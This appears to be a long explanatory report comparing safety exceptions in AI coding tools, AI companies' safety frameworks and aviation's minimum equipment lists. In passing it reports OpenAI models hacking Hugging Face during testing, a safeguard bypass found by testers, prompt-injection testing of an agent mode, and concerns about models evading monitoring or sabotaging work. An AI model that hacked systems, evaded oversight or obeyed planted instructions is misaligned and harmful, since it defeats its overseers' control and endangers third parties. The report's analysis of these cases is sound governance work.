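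The missing second approval matters most here, because Amazon began requiring peer review for production access after the outage. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A colleague approving one deletion is much better placed to notice the problem than a developer answering a fiftieth prompt, but the colleague may tire too if agents produce a steady stream of changes. In a survey of 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

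Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune (2026) article, citing CNBC, reports that internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. A permission prompt would not have helped in that case, because a person made the change. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

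Amazon's push for adoption seems to have succeeded. When the company later let staff use rival coding tools, a spokesperson said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. None of the published accounts mentions a similar target for second approvals. Engineers would have known that their managers were tracking Kiro use, though this doesn't prove that the adoption goal caused the outage.

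One Amazon team uses an agent in a way that depends less on prompts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. Reading data makes up 96.9% of its tool actions, and the team can restrict the rest. Early one Sunday, the agent investigated and wrote up a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer then had only to decide what to do, with the evidence already laid out. This approach would not suit the kind of task Kiro had in December, because repairs can't be limited to reading data.

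### Is the industry normalising deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), published a few days before the December outage, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as if it were reliable, predictable and safe, and let agents take consequential actions, even though the models do not consistently follow instructions and an attacker can plant misleading ones in material that an agent reads. Most of the time nothing bad happens. In his view, companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, so they lower their guard or skip human oversight entirely "because 'it worked last time.'"

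The essay came out months before Anthropic published its figures, several of which are consistent with it. The use of allow-rules was growing by about a percentage point a week. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, rather than compensating with extra scrutiny. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency among developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone.

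The tester experiment is weaker evidence for Rehberger, although it has the most striking numbers. Vaughan described a change in what a group at NASA believed. A tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones may not have read it, and probably has not concluded that such commands are safe. Fewer prompts might cure inattention but would not correct a false belief. Standing permissions are better evidence, because people grant them deliberately, often after a long run of sessions without problems. Some of that trust may still be justified if the agents have improved.

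Willison worries that nobody will care about these risks until an attack does real economic damage. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that knowing about incidents may not be enough to make developers careful. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This could be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey was not a representative sample and can't show what caused the difference. Amazon did tighten its rules after its own outage, which suggests it had not come to see such events as normal.

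Anthropic's new default, auto mode, is the hardest case to judge. The company says it tested whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That average user is already a product of the decline Rehberger describes. NASA similarly began to judge new damage against earlier flights instead of the original design. Anthropic concedes that auto mode's check is "arguably a regression" compared with a person who carefully reads every request.

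But few users met the careful standard, and a safeguard has to work for the people who use it. Anthropic also measured how often its check fails and published the results, whereas Rehberger criticizes companies that assume reliability. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios using planted instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, the firm had developed the attacks against an older model, and Rehberger's warning about the absence of successful attacks also applies to tests.

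Brandwine has been speaking about the normalisation of deviance since at least 2017, and he draws a different lesson from it. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would rather make a named person answerable for each agent. Agents at Amazon have their own identities, so logs attribute an action to an agent working on behalf of Eric rather than to Eric himself. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. The agent therefore has an owner, which most allow-rules lack, but the owner may learn what it did only after it has caused damage.

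The evidence on prompts favours Brandwine, as asking people more often would probably make them worse at answering. Rehberger's argument is stronger for permissions that developers grant on purpose and then leave in place. Anthropic could test it further by using data it already collects to check whether users narrow their allow-rules after an agent damages one of their projects.

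## Exceptions to AI companies' own safety frameworks

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, write their own safety rules, called frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities its models might gain, sets thresholds for them, and lists the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches one. The company also interprets these rules and decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so it can avoid a rule without formally granting itself an exception.

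### From promise to legal duty

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would follow their safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how well the companies follow their frameworks.

California turned part of that promise into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It applies to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a risk is catastrophic if a model could help kill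 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say and also lets them change the frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that finds one of its rules too strict can therefore write a weaker one without a waiver from the state.

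### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), a safety report on its newest coding model, treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had never given before. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests.

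OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards it requires for a model rated High in cybersecurity. Most are meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the model, but one concerns the model's own behaviour. For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff, who were already working with GPT-5.3-Codex.

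The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In a note it had added to the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording on this point "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

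OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. Next to the list of safeguards, the framework describes the danger they address, which is that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring might, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's control of every other risk. The entry for biological weapons doesn't mention autonomy or require safeguards against misalignment.

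But the list of safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also lets OpenAI cite a lack of autonomy as one argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. That suggests the requirement still applies to a model with little autonomy, and that OpenAI can meet it by demonstrating the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses. The critics' reading therefore seems better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the AI safety writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

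Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, whereas under its own reading, it had no obligation until it found evidence of autonomy. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule the ability out, but it did not apply the safeguards against misalignment because it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy. It also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

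The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security company, ran. OpenAI's experts may well have been right that the model lacked the ability, but that would not settle whether the company had followed its rule.

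OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. It concedes in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. On the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to delay large-scale internal use, build better monitoring, or argue its case on autonomy without a robust test.

The framework also contains a formal exception that OpenAI did not use. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Reinterpreting the framework does not require meeting these conditions. Similarly, a US agency needs less paperwork to reclassify an AI system than it needs for a waiver.

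### What happened to the disputed rule

There is no public sign that a regulator acted on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Nolan (2026) reported that critics again asked whether OpenAI had the safeguards it required for internal use.

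California did act on that incident. The state's attorney general opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, not to the February release.

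OpenAI was slow to clarify the rule. In August it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, nearly seven months after the note about ambiguity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the page for the April 2025 version.

In May 2026, OpenAI released a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under the California law. This document does not contain the disputed requirement, and most of the risk tiers in its section on loss of control "remain exploratory". OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In February, the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Since May, a similar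 complaint would be harder to bring under SB 53, because OpenAI has named a different document as the one it must follow.

### Anthropic's lapses and its new policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Gallagher summarises its logic as "if-then", meaning Anthropic would apply a certain safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain ability.

In October 2024, Anthropic listed its own lapses in following its safety policy, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late on a three-month schedule. It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged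 that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a three-day delay that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It responded by extending the testing interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but the extension was much longer than the delay.

Anthropic handled a doubtful case more cautiously in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy did not require one for a model below the threshold.

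Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also describes its published safety goals as "not hard commitments". The one remaining conditional promise is that if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

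The new policy requires more disclosure in return. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers any noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the safeguards described in the previous report. These reports are close to a public register of exceptions, though the policy does not require each exception to have an expiry date.

Anthropic updated its policy on reporting noncompliance in March 2026, adding more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff can report anonymously, and can choose a recipient outside the chain of command of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. The company must investigate, document its findings and update its board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether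 to tell the public.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the rules, a role that many exceptions lack. However, the same person interprets the policy, approves decisions about models, receives reports of violations and helps propose changes to it. The company limits this conflict of interest by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its main safety policy separate from the one it publishes to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, and calls the framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Having two documents means the state can enforce only the weaker promises, though there is an innocent reason for it, since a company that could be fined for missing any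 of its goals would probably publish less ambitious ones.

### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting a rule

| What the company does | Example | What outsiders can see | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule and leaves its wording alone | Anthropic's late evaluations, before the law existed | Often nothing, unless the company or an employee reports it | A violation, if the rule is in the company's legal framework |
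| Reinterprets the rule so that it does not apply | OpenAI's reading of the misalignment requirement | The new reading, if the company publishes it | Depends on whether the attorney general and the courts accept the reading |
| Rewrites the rule | Anthropic's version 3.0 | The old and new wording | Generally allowed, if the company publishes the change |

A company accused of breaking its own safety rule can often claim that it only interpreted the rule. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher considers this ignoring the rule, which seems right unless the rule exempted coding models.

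Google's case is closer to reinterpretation. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on the older model. The spokesperson later added that Google had done more safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been using the new model all along.

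Reinterpretation can also last longer than a single breach. OpenAI's reading exempts every later High model that the company judges to lack long-range autonomy. Rewriting a rule is more honest, since anyone can compare the versions, but it removes the original rule for every future model unless the company decides to bring it back. A waiver can expire, which leaves the original rule in force.

### The argument over flexibility

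Anthropic defends its rewrite as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives another reason. He says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had them could force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a very strict rule can make the measurements it depends on less reliable. OpenAI might likewise have hesitated to give GPT-5.3-Codex a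 precautionary High rating if that had automatically required every safeguard.

Others defend flexibility because nobody yet knows which rules are best. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set the standards. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

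Critics reply that a company will use this flexibility when a rule burdens it most. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's own account partly supports them. It describes the fear that a responsible company will pause and reckless ones will overtake it, but says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause anyway.

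Companies do sometimes follow flexible rules. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. It had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure over the hacking of Hugging Face, so the framework may not have been the only reason for the pause.

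The argument that rules should change as knowledge improves is persuasive, but it is a much weaker defence of letting a company decide what an existing rule means at the moment it wants to release a model. OpenAI could have kept its flexibility by publishing the narrower wording before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as the Midas Project argued it should have. Employees and critics could then have objected while there was still time to change the decision.

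### Who outside the company can see or refuse an exception

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of these people belong to OpenAI or its governing foundation. Outsiders tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release but had no power to block the release. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a technique for getting around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI described the result in the system card and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

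Anthropic has given somewhat more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors. The trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to order an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on most reports, and the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

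Outside reviewers at Anthropic can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. Their review of a report is mandatory only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and withholds important information. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. None of these reviewers has the power to approve or refuse each waiver, which investigators recommended giving to an independent authority at NASA after the Columbia accident.

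Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a company after a violation but does not approve models in advance. The law also protects certain employees who report violations to the state or to federal regulators, according to Latham & Watkins. These employees are probably the attorney general's best source on internal deployment, where there may be no public release to examine. Gallagher doubts that a fine of $1 million would deter OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion.

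In July, the hacking of Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would then have to monitor such models for serious incidents. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Monitoring during testing would address part of the Midas Project's February complaint, but it would not give anyone outside OpenAI the authority to decide, before a release, which reading of an ambiguous rule is correct.

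## Flying with broken equipment: aviation's time-limited exceptions

Airlines, like AI companies, lose money when a safety rule stops them, because an aircraft waiting for a spare part earns nothing. By default, every item that affects an aircraft's fitness to fly must work before take-off. But an airline may fly for a limited time with certain items broken if they appear on its minimum equipment list, which the aviation regulator must approve in advance.

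Since 1953, US airlines have been allowed to fly with some equipment broken, according to *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA's non-binding guide for airlines, *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), explains that not every flight needs all of an aircraft's equipment. An aircraft that won't encounter ice can do without de-icing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may not need a landing light.

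### How an airline defers a repair

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on 26 January, a pilot finds that the heater that keeps ice off an airliner's outside-temperature probe in flight has stopped working. The pilot writes the fault in the aircraft's technical logbook, and a mechanic looks for the heater in the airline's list. If it isn't listed, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone repairs the heater.

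In 2008, the Spanish airline Spanair had an entry for this heater, which Spain's accident investigators, CIAIAC, reproduce in *Report A-032/2008*, approved in July 2011. Spanair could fly without the heater if no icing was known or forecast on the route, and had ten days to repair it.

If the fault fits the entry, the mechanic puts an "inoperative" label on the display or control so pilots don't rely on it. Some entries also require substitute steps, which are compensating controls. A mechanic may have to lock a valve shut, or a crew without a satellite navigation unit may have to plan a route along established airways. The FAA tells airlines to spell these conditions out. It may not approve an entry that allows a broken item merely "provided procedures do not require its use".

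The repair period starts the next day, so a ten-day limit would run from 27 January to midnight at the end of 5 February. Airlines should also record the broken item in the document that releases the flight, and plan the flight around any limits the broken item imposes.

The captain then decides whether to take the aircraft, and under EU rules may refuse it even if the list allows the flight. If something else breaks while the aircraft is taxiing, the airline must repair or defer that too before take-off. Once the aircraft is in the air, the list no longer applies, and the crew follows its procedures for failures in flight.

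### Repair deadlines and extensions

The FAA sorts items into four repair categories. The day on which someone records the fault does not count towards the limits in days.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | The FAA |
| B | 3 days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| C | 10 days | The airline once, then the FAA |
| D | 120 days | The FAA |

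An airline can extend an exception by no more than its original time limit, so a ten-day exception can last 20 days before anyone outside the airline has to agree. The airline should tell the FAA within 24 hours of extending it. The FAA can take away the privilege of granting extensions from an airline that abuses it.

### Who owns a deferred repair

These rules divide the duties of an exception's owner among several people. The list entry gives the original justification, and the mechanic and captain have to confirm that it fits the current fault and flight. A supervisor monitors the exception by reviewing how many deferred items each aircraft has, why any repair is late and when it should be finished. The deadline sets when the exception must end, and the airline must plan for the staff and parts needed to meet it.

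The FAA asks airlines to assign the management of these repairs by job title. That makes the duties less likely to be dropped when someone leaves, as they were in the hospital example after the head of radiology left.

The deadline also changes what happens if nobody acts. NASA's waiver for the shuttle's booster joints had no known expiry date, so the shuttle could keep flying under it. An airliner that is still unrepaired after its deadline is no longer legally fit to fly. Somebody still has to notice the date, but an airline that forgets a repair can't claim that its old permission still applies.

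### Deciding before anyone is in a hurry

Most of the safety analysis happens long before a part breaks. The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA inspectors, engineers and other specialists develops it, usually before the type enters service. Each airline bases its own list on the master list. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA must approve it. Under the general US rule in eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, an approved list and its letter of authorisation count as a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval for a modified design, so an aircraft that meets the list's conditions still legally conforms to an approved design.

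If an airline wants to add an item installed after the aircraft type was certified to the list of equipment that may be broken during flight, the FAA asks what will take over the item's function, how much work this will add for the crew and whether any emergency procedure depends on the item. The airline must also consider "the next most critical failure", meaning what else could break while the item is out of order and how serious that would be.

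Because of this analysis, the mechanic at the gate does not have to work out, with passengers waiting, whether a flight without the item would be safe. The mechanic only has to decide whether the fault fits the entry and carry out the required steps. The engineers who argued about cold O-rings the night before Challenger's launch had no such analysis to consult.

The advance analysis is weaker for combinations of faults. An aircraft may have several deferred items at once, and a fault in one system can affect another. The FAA tells airline staff to be aware of this, which leaves part of the judgement to people who may be under pressure to depart.

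### The Spanair accident

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 with 172 people on board was about to take off from Madrid for Gran Canaria when its crew noticed that the outside-temperature probe had reached 104°C. The probe's heater should work only in flight, but it had come on while the aircraft was on the ground. The crew returned to the parking area.

Mechanics confirmed the fault and found the entry for the heater in Spanair's list. About 12 minutes after the aircraft parked, one of them radioed a supervisor, who also consulted the list. The mechanic then proposed cutting the heater's power by pulling a circuit breaker, and the captain agreed. They labelled the display, recorded the deferral and released the aircraft. Nobody had found out why the heater was on. Spanair had a spare aircraft available, but the captain chose not to use it.

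At 14:24, the aircraft took off without its flaps and slats extended. These movable wing surfaces give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled almost immediately and crashed, killing 154 people. An alarm should have warned the pilots during the take-off run, but it did not sound.

CIAIAC concluded that the pilots had failed to set the flaps and slats and had then missed several chances to notice. The captain interrupted one checklist just as they reached the flaps and slats item, asking the first officer to request permission to taxi. In the last check before take-off, the first officer read out the correct flap setting, but neither pilot confirmed that the flaps were in that position.

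### The uncertain link to the broken heater

The heater and the take-off alarm shared a relay, an electrical switch that signalled to both systems whether the aircraft was on the ground. If the relay wrongly signalled that the aircraft was flying, the heater could come on and the alarm would stay silent. The hot probe might therefore have been the only visible sign that the alarm was not working.

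Investigators recovered the relay and found that two of its contacts had at some point fused and separated again. This probably explains why the heater came on and why the fault came and went. But their tests showed that those contacts could stick without affecting the part of the relay that served the alarm. A failed coil or a loss of power to the relay could have disabled both systems, but the coil worked in tests, and other equipment on the same power supply seemed to have been working.

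Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's original manufacturer, knew of six earlier cases in which a hot probe and a failed alarm test occurred together. Replacing the relay fixed the problem in four of them. These cases make a common cause plausible, but CIAIAC could not reliably establish one for this crash. It also could not rule out faults in the alarm's wiring or throttle switches, because the crash had destroyed much of the evidence.

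The breaker that the mechanics pulled for the deferral had no effect on the alarm, but pulling it cut power to a panel that the automatic throttle needed. Neither the list entry nor the label on the breaker mentioned this, and the first officer kept returning to whether the automatic throttle would work. CIAIAC found that this preoccupation distracted the first officer from other duties. It also thought that the delay and the hot cabin might have made the captain feel rushed. The evidence that the deferral contributed to the crash by distracting the crew is therefore better than the evidence for a shared electrical fault, though it is hard to say how much the distraction mattered.

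COPAC, the professional body for Spain's commercial pilots, argued in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that the official investigation report's conclusions invited misinterpretation and that the report did not fulfil the purpose of an accident investigation. COPAC had an interest in disputing the report because it represents pilots, whom the investigators had largely blamed, but its objections could still be right.

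### Whether the mechanics should have found the cause

Spanair's procedure required mechanics to check whether they could fix a fault before using the list. EU rules did not require them to diagnose the fault. The European Aviation Safety Agency saw no safety benefit in searching for the cause if an airline used the list correctly. Spain's aviation safety agency disagreed and thought the airline should identify the cause before using the list.

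The authorities also disagreed about whether the entry, which applied to an "inoperative" heater, covered this fault. The FAA, Boeing and the Spanish agency argued that a heater giving off heat was working. CIAIAC replied that the heater was also supposed to stay off on the ground, so it could count as inoperative. Both readings are defensible, but the second makes it easier to depart. When the mechanics pulled the breaker, they also made the heater fit the entry under either reading, but they learned nothing about the original fault.

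Searching for the cause of the heater fault might not have prevented the accident. CIAIAC points out that the mechanics could have repaired the heater and still left the alarm broken, and that the approved manuals would not have prompted them to test the alarm. Replacing the relay would have helped only if the faulty relay had also disabled the alarm.

A better list entry would have been more reliable. Spanair's list already required a working take-off alarm before an aircraft could fly with a broken parking-brake indicator. CIAIAC recommended that the FAA add a similar test to the master list's entries for the temperature probe and its heater. The test would have revealed the alarm's failure, whatever the cause, if the alarm had already failed when the mechanics were there.

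Spanair could also have tested the alarm more often. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended a test before every flight, but Spanair required one only before the first flight of the day. The probe had never overheated before a first flight, so the daily test could have missed a fault that affected both systems. In October 2008, European regulators made the test compulsory before every flight.

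### When the logbook is incomplete

A repair deadline works only if someone records the fault. The Spanair aircraft's flight recorder showed that the probe had overheated six times in three days, including the day of the accident, but crews logged only three of these episodes. After the first two entries, mechanics in Madrid and Barcelona tested the system, could not reproduce the fault and returned the aircraft to service. The ten-day limit therefore did not begin until the day of the crash.

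CIAIAC also found that about 76% of the maintenance entries it examined in the logbook from the previous six months did not cite the instructions the mechanics had used. This does not prove that the mechanics did the work badly, but the investigators warned that staff could come to regard leaving out these references as normal. Vaughan described a similar process at NASA.

In July 2009, another crew noticed a hot probe while taxiing an MD-87 in Palma de Mallorca. They remembered the accident and tested the take-off alarm, which failed. The rules did not allow a flight without the alarm, and the crew had no authority to substitute another check. They made a sensible one anyway, confirming that the aircraft was correctly set for take-off, then logged the fault and flew to Barcelona.

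The list did not prevent the Madrid crash. The crash shows that an exception can have a deadline, a label and people responsible for it and still be based on an incomplete analysis, although a single accident cannot establish how often deferred repairs cause harm.

### What AI systems lack

Aviation's scheme depends on engineers being able to name an airliner's parts, count them and often switch them off one at a time. AI systems only partly meet these conditions. An organisation could make a similar list of the safeguards around an AI system, such as a second reader, a log or a filter, but the model itself is harder to divide. If a medical AI scribe keeps inventing drug doses, a technician has no separate dose component to label "inoperative".

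Aviation also has long records of how parts fail. Boeing received 103 reports of faulty temperature readings or related problems on this family of aircraft between 2000 and 2008, but the master list still did not require a test of the alarm. AI developers usually have much shorter records, and they may replace a model within months, so an analysis of one version may not hold for the next. They also lack good tests for some dangerous abilities, as OpenAI conceded about long-range autonomy.

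AI regulators have less power over exceptions than the FAA, which must approve an airline's list before the airline can use it. Federal agencies report their AI waivers to the White House budget office but don't need its approval, and California's attorney general can penalise an AI company only after a violation.

Aviation also relies on qualified people to apply the list. The mechanics who worked on the Spanair aircraft were licensed for that type, and the captain had a legal right to refuse to fly it. A developer needs no licence to give a coding agent standing permission to run any command. The EU AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but not licensed ones.

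An organisation can still set deadlines without fully understanding its AI model. A hospital could decide, before any staff shortage, that its scan-reading tool may run without a second reader for at most three days and only on routine scans. If the second reader hasn't returned by then, the hospital would stop using the tool. It could enforce that limit with a calendar, but to know whether three days is safe, it would need evidence of how often the tool makes mistakes that a second reader would catch.

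## Exception rules compared

Of the nine cases in the table, only airlines work under rules that require almost every exception to have a responsible person, a deadline and approval from outside the organisation.

| Case | Who approved it | Who recorded it | Owner | End date | Substitute safeguard | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's booster joints | NASA managers | NASA, in signed waivers | Yes | None known | Extra engineering reviews | Reviewers compared new damage with old damage |
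| Barcode scanning | Nobody, or a manager tacitly | The computer logged overrides, but logged copied barcodes as normal scans | No | No | Sometimes, such as asking the patient's name | Some logged scans did not identify the patient |
| Unapproved AI tools | Often a direct manager, tacitly | Usually nobody | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Employers could not review or stop tools they did not know about |
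| ChatGPT at CISA | Not published | Not published | Unclear | "Temporary", with no published date | Alerts and unspecified "controls" | The alerts came after the uploads |
| US federal AI systems | The chief AI officer for waivers, another official for new categories | The agency, usually briefly | For waivers | Yearly check for waivers, nothing for new categories | Not required | Agencies could remove safeguards by changing a category |
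| Face recognition in New Orleans | Nobody with authority over the rule | The city kept no count | No | No | Officers' own quick research | Police left the alerts out of most of the case reports that reporters could check |
| AI coding tools | Usually the developer alone | The tool, in a settings file | Seldom | Seldom | An automated check or sandbox in some tools | People stopped reading prompts and granted very broad permissions |
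| AI companies' safety frameworks | The company | The company, often publicly | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes | Companies decided what their own rules meant |
| Airlines' broken equipment | The regulator in advance, then the mechanic and captain | The airline, in a logbook | Yes, divided by job | Yes | For some items | Spanair's list required no alarm test, and crews left some faults unlogged |

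### Drift, hidden use and new definitions

NASA's entry in the table looks better than most. Its managers had the authority to sign waivers, and engineers reviewed the damage before they signed. The standard slipped anyway, and another signature or more documentation would probably have changed little. NASA needed someone who had to state at each renewal how far the joints now were from their original standard.

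Nurses, office workers and New Orleans police officers left too few records for anyone to notice a drift. An expiry date can't end the use of a barcode stuck to a doorframe, because nobody approved it. Managers first have to find such workarounds by watching people work or giving them a reason to speak up.

Federal agencies and AI companies often avoided a safeguard by deciding that it did not apply. A waiver procedure, however good, has no effect on a system that nobody thinks needs a waiver. An organisation therefore has to control who may decide whether a safeguard applies and what evidence they must give.

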